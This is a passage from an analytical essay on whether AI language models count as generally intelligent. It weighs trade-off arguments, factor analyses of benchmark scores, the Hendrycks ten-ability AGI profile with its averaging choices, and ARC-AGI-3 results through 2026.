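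This result depends on giving every sequence equal weight. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter point out that equal weights make the past useless as evidence. After 1,000 years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. The world has regularities, and a learner that expects simple patterns does better in it than one that expects none. So two learners, such as a person and a random guesser, can have the same average over all possible problems even though one is far better at the problems anyone will meet.

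*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) discusses stronger results that don't need an average. For every learner, there is some task at which it fails and another learner succeeds. For instance, each day's colour could be the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. This rules out a perfect learner, but it doesn't imply that every gain comes with a loss. The paper also notes that if a machine misses some regularity, one can always build another that catches it and everything the first machine caught. In our terms, the second machine dominates the first. However, the theory sets aside most practical limits on time and memory, which are what Kelly has in mind when he talks about engineering.

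Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give practical reasons for AI systems to specialise. A system with fixed resources has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. Training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same parts of the network. They argue that a system that also had to fold laundry wouldn't match AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But they allow an exception for a system that specialises internally, for instance by sending each request to a dedicated part of itself. This is a large exception, because developers already build models that work this way.

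Even without the exception, the argument compares a generalist with specialists, while "smarter than humans" compares the generalist with people. Suppose a person scores 6 at each of two tasks, and a machine has 20 points to divide between them. If the machine splits its points evenly, it scores 10 at each task and beats the person at both, though it would lose to a machine that put all 20 points into one task at that task. A trade-off prevents the generalist from beating people at everything only if it has too few points in total, and Kelly gives no reason to think people are near the limit.

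The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defends a broader version of the trade-off claim in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He accepts that the theorems cover all possible problems, including ones that nobody will ever face, and relies mainly on evolution instead. No organism could resist heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. This is a good argument against a machine that beats every specialist at its own speciality. But a reader replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, trade-offs or not. Hoel has since added that single systems now do well at many tasks, which his original essay didn't anticipate. He expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

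### Are people general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed about whether human minds are general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun considers our generality an illusion. He says we are bad at chess because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but says a brain is general because its design could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

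Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer that brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but it counts against human generality only if "general" means good at nearly every possible problem. They also say that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of incredible things, which is close to what most people mean by general intelligence. If the term required more, no person would qualify, and a model's failure to qualify wouldn't distinguish it from us.

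### Filling a gap with a tool

A tool can raise a system's score on a weak dimension. Suppose a model scores 4 for arithmetic, 8 for writing and 8 for planning, and a person scores 6 for each. Neither dominates the other. If the model can call a calculator, its arithmetic score rises to 10 and it dominates the person. Giving the person a calculator too would be fairer and would raise their arithmetic score to 10, but the model would still dominate because it would tie on arithmetic and lead on writing and planning.

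Tools also make it easier for a model to be a generalist, since a model that can call a calculator doesn't have to devote much of its own network to long multiplication. Kelly wrote that machines as a class can beat a person's physical achievements, although no single machine can beat an average person at everything. The distinction between a single machine and the whole class is less useful when a model can run other programs, because the user gets the benefit of all of them.

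A tool helps only if the model recognises when it needs one and gives it the right problem. A calculator won't help if the model enters the wrong column of numbers. Some gaps are much harder to fill. Kelly wrote in early 2026 that models forgot their users' corrections by the next conversation, and he considered this a major reason they had not replaced human workers. A file of notes can preserve a correction, but the model still has to write down the right lesson and apply it to a case that looks different.

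### What "only along some dimensions" concedes

Someone who says that a model is smarter than people only along some dimensions accepts that it is smarter along those and denies that it is smarter along all of them. The denial may well be correct, but it doesn't settle whether the model is generally intelligent, since no human is smarter than every other human along every dimension either.

Whether a mind is generally intelligent depends on whether its abilities are adequate. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss a similar proposal by the linguist Sassoon, that a person counts as intelligent if they reach a threshold on enough dimensions. They object that if "more intelligent" worked the same way, two people who passed the same number of thresholds would count as equally intelligent even if one was better at everything. This objection applies to ranking minds by thresholds, but a claim of general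 intelligence doesn't need a ranking. If the threshold for adequacy is 3 out of 10, both A and B are adequate at all three abilities. If it is 5, only B is, although A still has the higher average when knowledge counts for 60%.

A single strange mistake is therefore weak evidence against general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. They also say that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model has the broad abilities such a score might suggest in a person.

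Whether a weakness in one dimension matters depends on the job. A model that can't fold laundry may still be an excellent tax adviser. But if it can't tell when a client has left out a source of income, that client's return will be wrong however well the model knows tax law.

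## Whether one general ability explains scores across benchmarks

If models that score higher in mathematics usually score higher in law and programming too, one model will often be better than another at nearly everything, even if intelligence has many dimensions. Researchers can check whether scores go together in this way by comparing many models on many benchmarks, a method borrowed from psychologists, who have used it on people for more than a century.

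### Spearman's finding in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern across many tests and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they don't tend to rise or fall together.

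Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to every score. Psychologists now estimate g using factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables, or factors, that could account for many correlations.

The table shows the correlations between four of the tests in Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 language models. The models had to choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, solve school word problems, answer questions on passages about European history, and answer questions about health.

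| | Everyday scenes | Word problems | History | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| History | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Health | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |

First we rescale the tests so that each has a variance (a measure of how widely the models' scores spread out) of 1. Then we combine each model's four scores into one, weighted to account for as much of the total variance as possible. In this table, the combined score correlates at 0.88 with everyday scenes, 0.82 with word problems, 0.95 with history and 0.97 with health. Squaring a correlation gives the share of a test's variance that the combined score accounts for, so the shares are 78%, 67%, 89% and 95%. Their average is 82%, which is what "one factor explains 82% of the variance" means.

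The 82% describes differences between models, not the share of questions they got right or the share of what goes on inside them that is general. How high it is also depends on the number of tests, because even with four unrelated tests, the best combined score would account for 25%. The calculation above is principal component analysis, the simplest version. Factor analysis proper first sets aside the variance that belongs to one test alone, so it usually gives a lower figure. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50%.

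### A cause or a summary?

Psychologists agree that the correlations exist but not on what causes them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that would cause the pattern. Spearman believed the pattern had a cause, which he called mental energy. Others have suggested that the cause is the brain's speed or efficiency, or a particular network within it.

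Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores on different tests could correlate without a general ability. If people have 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws equally on 60 of them chosen at random, two tests will share about 36 skills. Their scores will then correlate at about 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6, although none of the skills is general. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that developing one ability helps develop others, as when reading well makes it easier to learn history. On either view, g summarises a person's abilities without causing them, as a price index summarises prices.

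In 1983 the psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the emphasis on a single ability and argued that people have several fairly independent intelligences, including linguistic, musical and spatial ones. The positive correlations between scores on standard tests are evidence against complete independence among the abilities those tests cover. They are weaker evidence about music or physical skill, which the tests mostly leave out.

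### The general factor in models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies, which left 591. They analyzed the models' scores on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

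Three analyses from 2026 found the same broad pattern with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 copy of the same leaderboard, including four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use. For the third analysis, Krakauer compiled scores mainly from developers' own reports.

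| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that the largest factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting some models more than once in different settings | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The figures don't show the factor getting stronger from one row to the next. Krakauer's 90% comes from the simpler method and only five tests, and even five unrelated tests would give at least 20%. Ilić and Gignac's 66% is better evidence because it comes from far more models and a stricter method.

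Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts scores, by withholding each of the four work benchmarks in turn and estimating models' scores on it from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the withheld scores. Three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage reversed with a different family of prediction methods. A single number therefore accounts for most, but probably not all, of the differences between these models.

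*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability, but it also cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second component. This component, called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models at the time. The single scale leaves out this difference, so two models with the same overall score could suit different jobs.

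How many further factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for when to stop looking. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a more permissive rule than Zhu's. Burnell and colleagues had earlier identified three factors using only 29 models. These results are compatible with a strong general factor, because the smaller factors can correlate with one another.

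### Coding, hard knowledge and the decline of 2024

Krakauer's paper contains the best-known evidence that the general factor is weakening. It covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing. Among eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlate positively, with an average of 0.82. (The paper at one point attributes these 28 correlations to a set of six benchmarks, which has only 15 pairs. Those 15 are positive too.)

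The weakest of the 15 correlations is 0.04, between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions on academic subjects. Krakauer takes this to suggest that programming and hard knowledge are nearly independent. The data can't support that conclusion, because only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. MMLU-Pro is also recent, so most of the models with scores on it were already good at HumanEval. When models all score near the top of HumanEval, it is hard to tell from their scores which are better at programming.

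To see whether the factor changed over time, Krakauer compared models released close together. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variance on the five core benchmarks. Among seven from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77%. One number could therefore capture a smaller share of the differences between models, while the models' scores were rising.

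Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all relied on larger networks and more data, then began to specialise in reasoning, coding or tool use. This is plausible, but each group had only seven models, and the average score rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ on the easier tests. Krakauer reports an even lower figure of 64% on four benchmarks for models released after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models, too few to test for a second factor.

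Krakauer also removes the general component, finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, and interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing the general component would by itself produce much the same result. If we subtract a model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a high remainder on one test means lower ones elsewhere. With five equally variable tests, the correlations between remainders must average about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, because the subtraction doesn't determine which tests pair up.

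### Size, money and release date

The most serious objection to the general factor is that models differ widely in size and training, and more of either tends to raise every score. Suppose four small models score (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20) and (40, 40) on coding and history. Among these models, the two scores are uncorrelated. Now add four large models, each scoring 40 points higher on both tests than its small counterpart. The two scores are also uncorrelated among the large models, but across all eight models the correlation is 0.8.

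Among real models, Ilić and Gignac found that general ability correlated at 0.54 with the number of adjustable numbers in a model, with the largest gains among small models. Kearns (2025) went further in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that the dominant factor is illusory and reflects model size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, so it is in doubt if a supposed test of general ability mostly measures model size.

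Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to following a sequence of swaps. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but the remainder is about as strong as the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests.

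Kearns's other main result is also weaker evidence against a single general ability than it first appears. In the standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that all the factors jointly explained. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which added model size and put the scores on a different mathematical scale, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Changing only the scale gave 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor split up even without adding model size. Kearns's model also lets the factors correlate, so finding several doesn't rule out something they share.

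Developers seldom publish the size of their best recent models, so Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. In Krakauer's data, the largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 75% to 60%, with an uncertainty range from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. One factor remained dominant in both datasets after the adjustment.

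If enlarging a network and training it on more text improves its performance in law, medicine and programming together, that is a kind of generality, so size shouldn't be treated only as a confound. Enlarging a chess engine has no such effect. But a wealthy developer may also buy separate training data for each field. Its models would then lead in all three even if nothing they learned in one field helped in another. The correlations would look the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether a model is a general learner or a large collection of separately trained skills. Ilić and Gignac leave a similar question open, saying that their factor may reflect "achievement", or what models have learned from training, rather than intelligence.

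### Overlapping benchmarks

A general factor can also come from giving nearly the same test several times. Suppose two tests are unrelated, and we add two exact copies of the first. One factor now accounts for 75% of the variance in the four tests, though we have learned nothing new about the models.

Real collections of benchmarks are less repetitive than that, but their tests can still overlap. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and their three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests are narrower than the ones psychologists give people, with none for spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But they point out that people's scores on verbal tests, which are also similar to one another, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Zhu's mix of academic and work benchmarks is broader, and its average correlation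 was still 0.79. Overlap probably inflates the general factor without creating it, at least among tasks given to a model as text.

### Does human test theory apply to models?

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims that applying human intelligence tests to models is a category error. The main evidence is that two methods of marking the same 1,800 answers produced scores that correlated at only 0.175. One method gave credit only for an exact match with the expected words, and the other used a second AI model to judge whether the answer was right.

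This is a problem with the marking. In Reddy's own example, a model says that the capital of France is Paris and adds some history, and the exact-match method marks it wrong because the answer isn't the single word "Paris". A person who wrote the same answer would also get zero, so this failure doesn't show that intelligence tests don't apply to models.

The results for general knowledge are even harder to interpret. Reddy's abstract describes exact-match accuracy on knowledge as close to zero, then in the next sentence as 100% for every model. The results give 100%, but the AI judge's marks for the same answers ranged from 25% to 62%. A scoring fault is a much more likely explanation than an alien form of intelligence. Reddy also presents a "theorem" that the general factor in models has nothing in common with human g, but the paper only lists possible causes, such as correlations in the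 training data. It includes no proof and no factor analysis.

A better argument for caution is that psychologists usually study samples from a population of people, whereas models are products that companies design, select for release and often derive from one another. Kearns therefore doubts that there is a stable "population" of models from which to draw conclusions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* likewise calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. We can use factor analysis to describe how models' scores vary without assuming that the pattern has the same cause in models as in people.

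### Why a general factor isn't human-level breadth

The studies are evidence against the view that a model's skills are unrelated. Zhu could predict most of the differences in how well models did professional tasks from their results in science and mathematics, which would not be possible if those skills were unrelated.

But models can have very large gaps in ability and still show a general factor, because correlations depend on how models compare with one another, and a weakness they all share has no effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the average score was 72% on everyday scenes and 18% on word problems, yet the two tests correlated at 0.58. If every model had scored ten points lower on word problems, the correlation would have been the same. A task that every model fails completely, as models without bodies would fail at folding laundry, has no variance and drops out of the analysis.

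A general factor is also compatible with a low level of ability. Researchers have found general factors in dogs and orangutans, and the factor in Ilić and Gignac's study included models that most people would now consider very weak. Gignac and Szodorai have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to positive correlations across tasks and not to human-level performance. By that definition AGI arrived some time ago, but only because the term no longer requires human-level performance.

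Haznitrama and colleagues found both a general factor and gaps of this kind. They also gave ten models a game in which a player opens boxes one at a time to find a token. Once found, the token moves to a box that hasn't yet held it. Eleven people who could see a record of their earlier moves scored 0.98 out of 1 on average. Several models had the same record but scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes as a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. Newer models may well do better. The factor analysis alone would not have revealed this weakness. Finding such weaknesses requires comparing models directly with people on each ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues have attempted for ten broad abilities.

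## Ability profiles: where models are strong and weak

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its profiles of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 score each ability separately.

### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of factor analysis. Most major IQ tests now follow it. Each ability counts for 10 points, for a maximum score of 100%.

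| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, society and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, producing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems that habit doesn't cover | 0 | 7 |
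| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
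| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Researchers call a profile like this "jagged" because it combines very high scores in some abilities with very low scores in others.

Both models are now out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two, so the 57% score describes a 2025 model and doesn't show how close current models are to AGI.

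The points also need careful reading, because many tests are all or nothing. A model gets no points for avoiding made-up answers unless its error rate on a set of factual questions is below 5%. It gets points for visual reasoning only if it passes every test in that group, including one on reading clocks. GPT-5 scored zero on both, but it could still have answered some of the factual questions correctly and understood some diagrams.

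Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient at everything on the list, not an ordinary graduate. For instance, full marks for finding patterns require a result at or above the 90th percentile on a set of visual puzzles, and about nine in ten people would fall short of that. A typical adult would therefore score below 100%, so GPT-5 was closer to a typical adult than its score of 57% suggests.

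### How to test for new memories

To test long-term memory storage, an examiner might show the model named cartoon aliens, teach it an invented cipher or give it a 3,000-word story. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the examiner asks it to name an alien, encrypt a message or explain why a character acted as they did. In some tests that cover a week, a user might tell the model how to sign formal emails, and the examiner later checks whether it still signs them that way without a reminder.

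To test what a model remembers from an earlier conversation, the examiner has to ask the questions in a new session with external tools switched off, so that the model can't reread the conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three kinds of memory tested: linking pieces of information, recalling the gist of a story or event, and repeating something exactly.

This zero differs from those that a strict pass mark produces. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights when training ends. Anything the model learns afterwards stays in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and a new session starts with that window empty. With tools off, the model can't carry what it learned in one session into the next, and a much better reasoner with the same design would fail in the same way.

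### How the average decides the verdict

Suppose one machine scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.05 on the tenth, while another scores 0.7 on all ten. The usual average, the arithmetic mean, gives the uneven machine (9 × 0.9 + 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.815. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, gives it (0.9^9 × 0.05)^(1/10), or about 0.67. A low score reduces the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1 ÷ score, even more.

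| | Uneven machine | Even machine |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.815 | 0.7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| Lowest score | 0.05 | 0.7 |

The uneven machine wins by the arithmetic mean and loses by all the others, although the scores are the same throughout.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets high scores on some abilities hide total failure at others. Fourati instead raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. A p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, 0 the geometric mean, and −1 the harmonic mean. The final score is the average over all values of p from −1 to 1.

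With the scores from the first version of the paper, GPT-5 averages 58% by the arithmetic mean, 16% by the geometric mean and about 0% by the harmonic mean. Its final score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

The 24% depends partly on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. With the current scores, this floor gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%. A floor of one hundredth would raise the mean to 39% and the final score from about 24% to about 36%. The choice of floor is arbitrary because no memory test can distinguish whether GPT-5's ability is a millionth or a hundredth of a person's.

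Fourati also argues that 24% fits other evidence better than 58%, because versions of GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of Chollet's grid puzzles. This is weak support, because the percentages are on different scales. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the same puzzles in July 2026. By Fourati's reasoning, that would support an overall score near 90%, whether or not the model's memory had improved.

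### Should one weak ability be a veto?

Fourati's underlying claim, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that a system that fails completely at memory or perception isn't general, however high its average, because abilities rely on one another. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs a way to store what is learned. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that an AI with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

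People are the best counterexample to the idea that a zero in any one ability rules out general intelligence. An adult who has been blind from birth could score zero for visual processing, which would make their geometric mean zero, yet they obviously have general intelligence. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories but still hold a conversation, do arithmetic and solve an unfamiliar puzzle. Few of us would say that this person, though seriously disabled, had lost their general intelligence.

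A defender of the veto can answer that amnesia restricts a person much more than blindness does. A blind lawyer can read a contract by touch or listen to it, but one who forgets each client overnight can't run a case without a great deal of help. General intelligence may include adequate competence at unfamiliar work, some of which takes weeks and depends on what the worker learns along the way.

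This answer seems right about jobs but not about the word "general". A memory gap limits how long a task can run more than it limits the range of subjects a model can handle. A model that forgets everything overnight could still give good advice on chemistry, contracts and bookkeeping in one afternoon, but it would fall short in all three if the work depended on last month's corrections. Whether that rules out general intelligence depends on how much long-running work the definition includes, which can't be settled by taking an average.

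### Human categories and equal weights

The ten categories are based on how people's scores vary, and models' scores may vary differently. Hendrycks and colleagues note, for example, that on-the-spot reasoning predicts how well people do on other mental tests but may not do so for AI. They gave all ten abilities the same weight because they didn't know which matter most in a machine.

They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and the choice can greatly change the score of a model with uneven abilities. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest, it would score 44%.

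The overall score also depends on how the tests within each ability are weighted. In one of the reasoning tests, the model must sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on each attempt, and notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this ability adaptation and give it 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, would presumably give it far more weight.

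A list drawn from differences between people may also omit abilities that nearly all adults share. Almost anyone can tell an instruction given by their manager from one quoted in a letter. Adults hardly differ at this, so factor analysis of their scores would not identify it as an ability, but a machine could be bad at it. The framework also excludes physical skills, and its sample questions are in English.

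A list of human abilities is still useful because the claim in dispute is that models match people. It is reasonable to test models on what people can do, even if the models do it differently. A driving test is sensible for a self-driving car, although examiners designed it for humans. The list would be a worse guide to how a model works inside, or to which of its abilities will improve together.

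### What ARC-AGI asks for

There are newer results on the ability that has little weight in the ten-part total. In the first two editions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In March 2026, Chollet (2026) introduced a third edition, ARC-AGI-3, made up of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to try things, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model can't do well on them just by having been trained on a lot of text.

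People solved all 135 games without instructions, The Decoder reported at the launch, though not everyone solved every game. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The scoring counts how many actions a player needs. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize at first used the second-best human as the standard, but found that one lucky early choice could decide the result. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among people who completed a level. This standard is higher than the typical participant's performance because it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

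Models went from almost nothing to high scores within nine months.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models tested | Below 1% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
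| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also reports that the winning score in the yearly contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

The replays help explain the rise. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 attempts from the spring. In a common failure, the model correctly identified what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Sometimes it settled on a wrong idea and did not revise it. By September, GPT-6 Astra was inventing a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

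ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but that prediction failed within six months of the launch. By then, language models had also learned the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions.

### New games or a familiar genre?

The games in the scored set were new to the models, but Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder points out that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the real ones.

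Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give this suspicion some support. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

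That is reasonable evidence that part of Opus 5's gain was narrow. The result covers only Opus 5, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's and Fable 5.2's later scores came from such training. Practice on similar games also isn't disqualifying in itself, since people who try these games have usually played others.

ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth edition of its test for early 2027, which will require models to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones.

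The results show that GPT-5's reasoning score is a poor guide to current models. But even full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total across the ten parts only from 57% to 60%, and its score for storing memories would still have been zero.

### Can outside memory fill the gap?

Users work around the memory gap by putting a whole project into the context window or letting the model search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computing power, overload the model's attention and stop working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a part that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

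Results on ARC-AGI-3 directly show how much better memory can help a model over a short period. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses old parts of the conversation. GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the first set-up to 99.9% in the second. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3%. Since the models were the same in both set-ups, lost information caused much of what had looked like weak reasoning.

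Whether to count the help is partly a question of fairness. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. That rule is sensible for ability profiles too, because a model that needs special software for each task is less adaptable than one that can use general-purpose tools.

Keeping track of one game is much easier than remembering what one learned last week. ARC Prize's human testers got through about nine games in 90 minutes, while Hendrycks and colleagues test recall after 48 hours or a week of other experiences. A high score on the games therefore doesn't show that outside memory has closed the gap in long-term memory.

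Examiners could find out by running the memory tests twice, once without tools and once with the notes and search included in an ordinary product. If a model could use its notes to apply the invented cipher a week later, it could keep new skills in practice, though not in the way a brain does. If it couldn't find the cipher, or applied it to the wrong messages, the zero in GPT-5's profile would still describe a weakness that matters at work.

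## What models have done in use, and the claim that AGI is here

In February 2026, when models still had gaps in their abilities, Chen and colleagues argued that general intelligence best explains what models had already done in conversation, examinations and ordinary use. Critics dispute the evidence, the standard for general intelligence and the inference. Models have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so parts of what both sides wrote are out of date.

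### The argument

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think we can recognise clear cases without one. They argue that people clearly have general intelligence, so a system's abilities are broad and strong enough if they compare well with a person's.

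According to Johnson, they reject four common demands for general intelligence. A system doesn't have to be perfect, because even experts have gaps in their own fields. It doesn't have to master everything. An octopus can control eight arms independently, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't. It doesn't have to be designed like a brain. And it doesn't have to surpass people, because that would be superintelligence.

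They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged in February that the leading models had reached the Turing-test and expert tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier, because hardly any person would reach it. Because we credit strangers with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, they conclude that we should credit the models too. The conclusion follows only if no other explanation of the models' performance is as good, and most of their critics offer an alternative.

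### The objections they answered

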